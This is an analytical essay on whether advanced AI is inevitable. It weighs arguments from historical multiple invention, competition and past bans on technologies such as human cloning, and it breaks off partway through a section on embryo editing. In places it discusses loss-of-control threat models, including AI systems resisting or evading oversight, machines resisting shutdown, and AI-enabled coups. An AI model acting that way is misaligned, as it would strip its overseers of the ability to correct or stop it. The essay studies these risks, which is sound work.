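# Is the eventual creation of advanced AI inevitable, and what would follow if it were?

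## What does it mean to call advanced AI inevitable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require thought when people do them. Many who write about its future, inside and outside the industry, believe that far more capable systems will come whatever anyone decides. Some also believe that these systems will inevitably bring a struggle for control, and then conflict. Such worries predate the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler observed in 1863 that machines were improving faster than humans, as Borretti (2026) recalls in the essay *On Inevitability*. Alan Turing later cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) when he raised the prospect of humans losing control, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023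 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently treated the development of AI as unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle."

Such remarks reflect technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than human choices shape it. The philosopher Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, describes it as the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people have started working on it. Eisikovits rejects this belief for AI on two grounds. AI companies depend on adoption, so they benefit when the public thinks it is unavoidable. American school districts also began to ban smartphones after years in which the phones had seemed a fact of life. The companies' motive is a good reason to check the claim that AI is inevitable, but it doesn't settle whether the claim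 is true. The smartphone bans are evidence that people don't have to adopt whatever engineers invent, but they have little bearing on whether engineers will invent it, because they only restricted the use of a technology that already existed.

### The argument in steps

In this argument, "advanced AI" means AI that can replace human labour in nearly all work or that surpasses humans in nearly all thinking.

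1. People will build advanced AI.
2. If they build it, there will be a struggle over control: over who controls the AI, or over what the AI controls.
3. If there is a struggle over control, there will be conflict, meaning war or some other destructive fight.
4. So there will be conflict.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth. Few people state the whole argument this plainly, but parts of it are easy to find. *Driven to Extinction*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), begins with the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. It concludes that such a system is very unlikely to stay under human control for long. A forum essay signed "A. Nobody" gives a version of the last step and calls war between rival AGI systems an "often-overlooked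 inevitability".

Each premise needs its own support, and people accept them in different combinations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. A person can accept this conditional claim and still work to prevent such AI from being built. Borretti, for example, argues that superintelligence would ruin humanity and that people can and should prevent its construction. People can therefore doubt premise 1 without being optimistic about what would follow if advanced AI were created.

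### What exists in December 2026

Part of premise 1 has already come true. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Bauschard (2026) reports in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as AGI Society (2026) pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. Astra's results on existing tests are impressive, though. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the goal in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. So general-purpose AI that learns new tasks quickly and operates a computer by itself already exists.

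Full automation and superintelligence do not exist yet. Bauschard, who settles on the label "proto-AGI", finds no evidence yet that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Physical work lags in particular. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that robots able to match humans at every task would require significant further progress. The term "AGI" can obscure this gap. It was once used in technical papers, and its meaning has shifted, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A speaker can treat the arrival of AGI in a modest sense as proof that AGI in the demanding sense must follow.

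### Three meanings of "control"

The word "control" in premise 2 is no more settled. One meaning is that humans keep control of AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) borrows four types of this control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, the system follows orders literally, which is unsafe when the literal order differs from what the speaker meant, and impossible when the order is "Disobey me". Under implicit control, it interprets orders using common sense. Under intention-based control, it models what the speaker wants and acts on that. Under delegated control, it does what it thinks people would approve of, without waiting for orders. A system with more room to interpret does less damage by taking orders literally, but is harder to predict. People who want a useful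 system therefore give up some control deliberately.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Official definitions differ on how severe it must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report of 2026 has a stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A model that its owner could not shut down for one afternoon would arguably meet the European definition but fall well short of the report's.

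Uuk and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems resist or evade human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions out of trust or under competitive pressure until nobody can follow them. The passive kind matters for the chain because humans could lose control of AI without a struggle, and premise 3 would then not apply.

Concentrated control means that a few people use AI to hold decisive power over others. Forethought describes how this could happen. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. A leader who replaces them with AI systems loyal to one person no longer needs their consent. Making AI obedient does not remove this danger and may increase it, since an army of machines that obeys a single general is still under human control. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told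 Qureshi in an interview that more gradual changes could also give a small elite de facto control over global political and economic decisions.

A struggle over control may set people against AI, people against other people, or one AI system against another. If someone defends premise 2 by pointing to rivalry between governments and premise 3 by pointing to machines that resist being switched off, the argument shifts from one kind of struggle to another.

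### Senses of "inevitable"

People add the word "inevitable" to premise 1, and sometimes to the conclusion, though none of the four lines of the chain contains it. Its meaning shifts easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten claims about what cannot be or must not be done, each true in its own way. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature rules it out. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because no one has built a plane that fast. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. An inevitable event is one that cannot fail to happen, so "inevitable" varies in meaning just as "cannot" does. For advanced AI, five meanings are worth separating.

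| Sense | Everyday example | The claim about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law requires it | The sun will rise tomorrow | Nature will produce it, as nature produces a sunrise |
| Bound to happen if research continues | A reader who keeps turning the pages will finish the book | It will come, provided that work on it goes on |
| Bound to happen under any realistic choices | Some drivers will break the speed limit tomorrow | Every course that people might plausibly take leads to it |
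| Beyond the power of any one actor | No driver can clear a traffic jam by staying at home | No company or state can prevent it by abstaining |
| Beyond the power of all together | Japan will have another large earthquake | Even a worldwide halt that everyone observed would fail |

Some people call advanced AI inevitable because of physical law, and others because they think even everyone acting together couldn't stop it. Both are claims of unconditional inevitability, meaning that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because advanced AI needs chips, electricity and engineers, and nobody would have it if everyone stopped supplying them. Borretti argues that the orbits of planets are inevitable in a way that human action is not. Still, people often describe the development of AI as if it were a natural process. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026)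 finds this language in essays by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic. It argues that both essays present AGI as the next stage of a long history, when it could equally be the contingent result of recent investment decisions.

The other three senses are kinds of conditional inevitability, meaning that the outcome will happen if some stated condition holds. For the single company or state, the condition is that the others carry on. This version is fairly easy to support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites an argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes, even though everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time. This version also allows that all of them could stop together, just as the road would empty if every driver stayed at home.

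The claim about realistic choices depends heavily on who decides what is realistic. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at one of the hearings that he did not think a pause in AI development would happen. *Shared (Mis)Understandings* connects that belief to his conclusion that legislation to slow AI will not happen either. But senators' votes are among the choices being forecast, so lawmakers who give up on a law because they expect it to fail help make the forecast true.

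People can also confuse being confident that AGI will arrive with thinking it inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes what could not have been otherwise from what the evidence shows. A detective who says that Fred cannot be the killer means that the evidence clears him, even though nothing prevented him from doing it. Similarly, a person may be sure that AGI will arrive and still think that people could decide against it. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy, a newcomer to the forum LessWrong, wrote that she was convinced AGI was coming but had not seen why it was inevitable, and asked whether people couldn't just decide not to build it.

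### Eventually and soon

Someone who has picked one of these senses may still leave out the date. Borretti objects that "inevitable" covers the entire future, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. Whether small chances add up this way depends on how they change over time. The trouble comes when someone infers from "this will happen eventually" that "we may as well do it now". Borretti compares this to reasoning that, since I must die someday, I might as well die today.

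The proposed fix is to call an event "n-inevitable" if it is inevitable within n years. Evidence can then bear on a claim such as "AGI is 5-inevitable". Borretti thinks such claims are false for AGI and superintelligence over short periods, chiefly because so few organisations can advance the frontier. By Borretti's count, there are in effect two leading companies, both in the same city, which must spend hundreds of billions of dollars for each modest advance. That concentration is decent evidence that governments could stop the work if they wished, but much weaker evidence that they will wish to. It therefore weakens the claim of collective powerlessness but hardly affects the claim about realistic choices.

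Some AI developers treat the pace of development as something they can change. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the development of powerful systems, as Daily Sabah (2026) reported in *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future*. The call makes sense only if the companies could slow down, but it is consistent with believing that advanced AI will eventually be created, since slowing down may only delay it.

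### Believers and sceptics

Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's government department, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreement over premise 1 is mostly about history, although it looks like a technical matter for engineers to settle. They sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing, which differ in how much uncertainty their members will tolerate in a prediction.

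| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is certain to come | It is likely, if certain conditions hold |
| Sceptics | Nobody can meaningfully predict technology over the long run, or the attempt deserves little priority | Long-run prediction is worthwhile, but the believers use the wrong model |

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the leading strong transformationalist. He concedes that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but argues that each technology builds on the last and climbs more steeply, so their combined growth is exponential. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. Weak transformationalists such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom say only that the outcome is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.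 The forecaster Theodore Modis, a weak sceptic, fits curves to history like Kurzweil, but thinks human progress as a whole may be in the middle of one large S-curve. Strong sceptics decline to make such long-range forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years.

The record of long-range curve-fitting gives some support to those who decline. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended the pattern to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis made the opposite error in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at about 72%. But Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and rising.

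They trace the dispute to three questions, none of which they think can be settled by scientific proof. The first is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and whether anyone could recognise it. The second is how long a stretch of history can support a prediction. The third is the balance between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold back other progress. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, growth is self-reinforcing; if the two keep level, growth is steady; if bottlenecks outpace innovations, it stagnates. One study they cite found that research productivity was halving roughly every 13 years, which weakens the case for self-reinforcing growth.

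On their account, a believer in AGI has to defend a favourable answer to all three questions, and a believer in its inevitability has to be certain of all three. That is a heavy burden, and they make it heavier than necessary by including exponential growth among the things a believer must defend. Premise 1 requires only that capability reach a certain level once. Steady progress will cross any fixed threshold, though later than exponential progress would, and an S-curve will also cross it unless it levels off below the threshold. Exponential growth therefore matters much more to whether AGI arrives soon than to whether it arrives eventually. The question about non-biological intelligence has also become less philosophical since they wrote in January 2025. A machine that works out the rules of an unfamiliar world is evidence about what machines can do, which is all that premise 1 is about,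 even though it does not settle what intelligence is.

Their remark about the effects of belief is harder to answer. If companies and states think AGI is inevitable, each has a strong reason to build it first, and the resulting race makes AGI more likely. They write that if AGI ever becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. That kind of inevitability depends on a belief that people can revise.

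## What is the case that advanced AI will be built whatever people choose?

If advanced AI were inevitable only because people believed it was, it would stop being so if enough of them changed their minds. The strongest arguments for premise 1 therefore rely on things that people can't easily change, such as the limits of nature, the rewards for building a powerful technology, and the pattern that past inventions have followed.

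### Possibility and competition

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) argues that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He uses "Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and change becomes too fast for anyone to control. He reasons that each advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, so forbidding an advance merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Vinge concludes that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

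The advantages of automation don't establish that conclusion by themselves. A government that bans AI on its own gives its rivals an advantage, but no rival would benefit from a ban that every government enforced. Vinge may be right that frightened governments could not agree on such a ban or could not enforce it, but he would have to show this.

Vinge was also more confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive because there were several routes to it. Besides AI, he listed large computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. Blocking one route would leave the others open. This makes superhuman intelligence of some kind more likely, but it supports premise 1 less, since a person with an enhanced brain is not an AI. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after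 2030, which is still four years away.

Vinge thought the Singularity was unavoidable but that people could still influence how it went. He compared them to someone starting an avalanche, since even the largest avalanche begins with something small. People have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" that make the result less hostile to them. He admitted that nobody may know which small change is the right one, and he thought that locking up a superhuman machine would not work. But because he treated the character of superhuman intelligence as partly open, a person can accept his argument for premise 1 without accepting the rest of the chain.

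### What continued research would reach

A second argument relies on time instead of competition. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. It uses the second sense of "inevitable" in the earlier table, in which something is bound to happen if research continues.

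Bostrom argues that short-term choices about research affect when a capability arrives, not whether it does. A capability that everyone neglects may still be reached by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He accepts that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time or not at all.

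This last possibility is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prevent advanced AI permanently. Suppose governments stopped the few companies that can now afford frontier research, but computer chips kept getting cheaper and knowledge of how to train AI kept spreading. Smaller and smaller groups could do what only the largest companies can do today. The ban would have to cover more people every decade, or else restrict the chips and the knowledge as well.

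Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people try. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. A permanent halt to AI research alone would be an example of the second. The antecedent would still hold, because research in biology, physics and the rest of engineering would continue. The conjecture therefore assumes that no such halt will last forever. Bostrom presents it as plausible and suggests that people may want to explore its exceptions. He also notes that someone could accept the conjecture but reject the antecedent, if they expect research to end before it is complete.

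He adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. How much this distinction matters depends on the kind of advanced AI. To replace human labour in nearly all work, businesses would have to install AI throughout the economy, and a society could decline to do that even if it knew how. Having a superintelligence is much harder to separate from using it, because a laboratory can't find out what such a system can do without running it.

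### Could superintelligence be too difficult?

Both arguments assume that advanced AI is possible and within reach. Vinge took the opposite view seriously, mentioning Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines and a minority view among researchers in 1992 that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If that minority was right, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. In that case, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate its design. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the number of transistors in the best circuits instead kept rising, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022.

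Thorstad nevertheless doubts that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are many times more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.
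- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm gets at most ten times faster.
- Physics sets limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove.
- More computing power buys less and less. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

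These are good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, but they barely weaken premise 1. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't call the singularity hypothesis physically impossible. Even with slow progress, AI could replace human labour, or surpass humans in nearly all thinking, without becoming thousands of times more intelligent than they are.

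Part of the doubt is also out of date. Thorstad suggests that people might measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and mentions François Chollet's ARC puzzles as a possible test. GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 scores came from ARC-AGI-3, a later test in that series, and are evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar tasks quickly. What Thorstad granted for argument's sake is therefore now close to fact. The scores don't show that progress will accelerate, and robots still lag. But in December 2026, someone who rejects premise 1 has better grounds for arguing that people might stop than that the engineering is impossible.

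### The tree of inventions

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that if advanced AI can be built, people could not decline to build it, because physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least roughly. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay.

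The argument begins with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before learning to generate it. Inventions therefore form a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design.

This is true, but it only tells us what has to come first. Nobody could build AI before there were computers, but inventing computers didn't oblige anyone to build AI. The tree also doesn't fix the order of inventions whose prerequisites already exist. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago observes, for example, that tools for defending computers don't have to come after tools for attacking them.

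Barnett and colleagues therefore need evidence that people take each step soon after it becomes possible, and they cite simultaneous discoveries. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each developed a jet engine in the 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

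### How often do people invent the same thing?

Sociologists have collected such coincidences for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?" In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining and that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his reasons was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them independently.

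The 1922 list is looser than its reputation suggests, because some entries group claims made decades apart. It credits the same results on heredity to Gregor Mendel in 1865 and to three other scientists in 1900, and it names three claimants for the typewriter, with dates from 1847 to 1875. Mendel's case supports the view that somebody would eventually have found the laws of heredity without him, but it counts against the view that discovery follows quickly once it is possible.

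People also disagree about what counts as the same invention. The legal scholar Mark Lemley says in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams independently arrived at almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) objects that he uses "invention" in a loose, everyday sense. It argues that patent law protects only what others in the field could not have made, and that true ties are very rare by that standard. It gives the example of the Wright brothers, who had flown before their supposed competitor Glenn Curtiss even thought of making aircraft. Bikard, who searches for "paper twins" that report the same scientific discovery, similarly writes in INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more identical than others.

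Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of independent discoveries, however long, can't show how common they are, and gathers studies of whole populations of ideas. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of protein structures found a similar figure. For American patents, Clancy uses "interferences", the proceedings that decided who came first when two applicants claimed the same invention. There were 1,329 decisions between 1998 and 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications.

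Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, got a very different result in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He looked for rival efforts on about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 72 cases, more than one inventor had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The count rises to 105 with the addition of serious attempts that failed and earlier descriptions of a workable idea, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor that he probably never built.

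| Sample | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Academic research projects, 1966 survey | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Successful US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | about 0.02% |
| Historic inventions, successes and near-successes only | 38% |
| Historic inventions, including failed attempts and descriptions | 55% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of sample. Most papers and patents concern small matters that few people care about, while important problems attract many people at once. Potter's example is stainless steel, which seven men in four countries discovered without knowing of one another. His figures may still be somewhat too high, because independence is hard to establish. Thomas Hancock, who looks like an independent inventor of vulcanised rubber, had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

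Advanced AI is clearly one of the important problems, and companies and governments worldwide know what it would be worth, so the higher figures are the better guide. They make it hard to believe that the future of AI depends on any single researcher or laboratory.

### Losing one inventor and stopping them all

If Bell had died in January 1876, the telephone would probably have appeared at about the same time, because Gray had the same knowledge of electricity, the same hope of profit and access to the same patent office. If every government had instead banned research on sending speech by wire, and enforced the ban, Gray would have had to stop too. Bell's and Gray's patent filings are strong evidence about what would have happened without Bell, but hardly any evidence about what would have happened under a ban, because nobody in 1876 was trying to stop the telephone.

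The same holds for every case on the lists. Two strangers arrive at the same invention because they share published knowledge, available materials, customers and sources of money. Removing one inventor leaves these conditions in place, but a collective decision may change them, for instance by cutting off the money or making the work a crime. So simultaneous discovery shows that a ban has to reach the conditions inventors share, but not that such a ban would fail.

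Merton (1963) acknowledged this limit in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He explained that a discovery several people made was "inevitable" only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. Historians know who solved a problem, but they seldom know how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely. Merton worried about officials who wanted to save money by funding only one team per problem. If they cut the number of researchers far enough, he warned, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He saw this as a danger because he wanted more discoveries, but someone who wants to delay a technology could use the same reasoning.

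Merton also held that great scientists make a difference. He argued that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would together have made the same discoveries eventually. Losing a genius can therefore delay a discovery even if it doesn't prevent it.

In the GPT-4 example, computing power became available because companies decided to design, build and buy the chips. Drago lists other decisions that sped up modern AI. Google published its design for the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, although secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, and general AI could be inevitable even if choices affect when it arrives. But if choices can speed up a technology by decades, they can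 presumably also delay it by as much.

### Civilisations that developed apart

Separate societies have also developed many of the same technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigation, cities with street grids, currency, the concept of zero, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. Elsewhere, civilisations independently developed writing, metalworking and the wheel. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but work in much the same way. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so certain technologies must appear at certain stages whatever a society's culture.

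Drago's counterexample is the wheel. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, even though the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago doesn't accept this, because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He also mentions Roman concrete, which nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years, and large regions of the world that never developed states.

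Drago may be too quick to dismiss the Aztecs' lack of strong draught animals, since the wheel would have been much less useful without them. But his example holds whatever the explanation. The Aztecs had the idea of the wheel, as well as roads and goods to move, and still did not adopt it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that certain technologies must emerge at each stage. The Aztecs also had no ocean-going ships or firearms in 1519. The two societies had converged on the basics of settled life but not on the advanced technologies of the day, which are a closer parallel to AI.

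More recent separations are a better test because their records are fuller. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. The share of citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%, and to judge by the titles of their papers, the two groups worked on increasingly different topics as the war went on. Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War. After the Soviet Union opened up, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, whose compatriots had worked extensively on such problems. When people can't copy one another, they don't reliably make the same discoveries within a few decades.

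All this weakens the claim that every society develops the same technologies in the same order. It weakens premise 1 less, because advanced AI needs only one builder. If one society used the wheel, the world would have wheels even if a thousand others ignored it. Hardly any societies are isolated today, and an idea that works in one country soon reaches the rest. If anything, a new technology has more chances to appear in the modern world than it had in Aztec Mexico, and fewer places could go without it for long.

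### Advantages too large to forgo

Barnett and colleagues admit that societies have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, but they argue that nuclear power has close substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an edge. They therefore conclude only that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

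The evidence offered for this claim is nuclear weapons and three other cases. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but within five years it had spread through the internet. All three restrictions failed, but each began after the technology already existed and was meant to limit its spread or its effects. Stopping people from building something for the first time may be easier, since there is nothing yet to smuggle, or harder, since nobody can be sure what to look for.

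The paper argues that AI will offer an overwhelming advantage because it can do whole jobs. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room faster, but somebody still has to be in the room. A robot that cleans by itself removes that limit, and a factory can make a thousand of them for a thousand rooms. The paper argues that the same is true of almost every job, so AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them, and a country that refuses it will fall far behind. This is a strong argument about what businesses will want to buy, but it assumes they will be allowed to buy it, which a ban would change.

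Drago complains that Mechanize changes its position over the course of its essay. It first says that "technologies emerge almost spontaneously when the necessary conditions are in place", but by the end it says this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. He also calls the position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say the advantage was decisive whenever people develop a technology and too small whenever they don't.

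The first complaint is right. Once the claim covers only technologies with huge advantages, most simultaneous inventions and Aztec street grids are no longer evidence for it, because they concern technology in general. The evidence that remains is the few cases in which people tried to hold back something enormously useful. The second complaint is only partly right. The explanation given for cloning, that its benefits would take decades to arrive, doesn't depend on whether anyone has cloned a person, so one could use it to predict which technologies people can forgo. But when a society does forgo a technology, defenders of the claim can always answer that not enough time has passed. To make the claim testable, they would have to add a date, as with Borretti's "n-inevitable".

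Drago's own model for AI is renewable energy. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power until it could compete with fossil fuels. He hopes a similar effort could produce AI that makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them, and he thinks top AI researchers have real influence over the outcome because they are scarce. The energy case shows that people can change which technology wins, but the world still burns a great deal of coal, so it doesn't show that they can keep the losing technology from being built. AI that assists workers could therefore delay full automation, or make it less attractive, without ruling it out.

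Keller Scholl shares much of Mechanize's outlook but makes one of the more telling criticisms in *Water Above the Ocean*. Scholl accepts that how a society produces things does much to determine what kind of society it is. For example, farming with ploughs rewards physical strength and has produced more patriarchal societies than farming with hoes. But Scholl points out that a great deal of water sits in mountain lakes and never reaches the valley floor, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult, and the Amish still live without much of modern technology.

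The Amish are a weak example for premise 1, since their restraint never stopped anyone else from building anything. Scholl's better point is that how an inevitable change happens still matters. In his view, Britain was always going to lose its colonies, but Canada and Australia left gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A faster transition to AI would likewise leave societies less time to prepare. So even someone who thinks advanced AI is inevitable has reasons to care how fast it arrives, and measures that only delay it may be worth taking.

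There is also reason to be careful with the historical record, because it comes from a world of rival states and companies that seldom acted together, and the ability to act together can change. A civilisation that learned to form shared aims and carry them out could choose which technologies to develop in a way that past societies could not. But if humanity needs a century or more to develop this ability and advanced AI is ten or twenty years away, the ability will come too late. A much smaller achievement might be enough, however. Governments don't have to direct all technology to hold back one part of it, particularly a part that for now needs enormous data centres and rare chips.

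## Have societies ever held back a useful technology?

Governments and scientists have held back particular technologies many times. Some of these technologies never appeared, some appeared late, and some appeared but had little use. Only the first outcome, if it happened with advanced AI, would make premise 1 false, because a single builder is enough to create it. How closely a case resembles AI depends on who wanted the technology, how large and quick its advantage was, what alternatives existed, and whether anyone could have detected cheating.

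### Cloned children

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many people expected a human clone to follow. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, quotes Richard Seed, a physicist who said in 1998, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." As far as anyone knows, no human clone has been born. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, pointed out that scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years, yet nobody had even announced a plan to make a baby from one.

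The law explains only part of this. In 2004 fewer than 30 of 191 states had outlawed reproductive cloning, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and the United States was not among them. The United Nations adopted a declaration on cloning in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. In *The global governance of human cloning*, Langlois (2017) calls the declaration's wording ambiguous because it prohibits cloning only "inasmuch as" cloning is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

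A better explanation for why prevention has worked so far is that hardly anyone had much to gain from cloning a person. Most people who can't conceive want a child, not a copy of someone, and they can turn to fertility treatment, donors or adoption. A government that hoped to clone its best scientists would have to wait decades for the results. Cloned embryos once looked valuable as a source of stem cells for medicine, but Greely notes that a competing method has since cast doubt on that use. Dushyanthen (2026) reports in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born* that cloning is still inefficient and costly. An attempt on humans would therefore probably mean many failed pregnancies. A secret clone would be hard to detect, since nobody would know which child to test.

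### Gene-edited children

More people want to edit the genes of embryos, which would change the child and the child's descendants. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A survey of 106 countries described in Dalhousie University's *Media Opportunity* (2020) found that 70 banned heritable editing outright, five banned it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. The countries adopted these bans without a worldwide treaty.

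Embryo editing has only a small medical advantage, because parents can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass one of 19 genetic disorders to every embryo. Making children smarter or stronger would be a larger benefit, but intelligence depends on many genes as well as upbringing, so editing may do little for it, and parents would wait years to find out.

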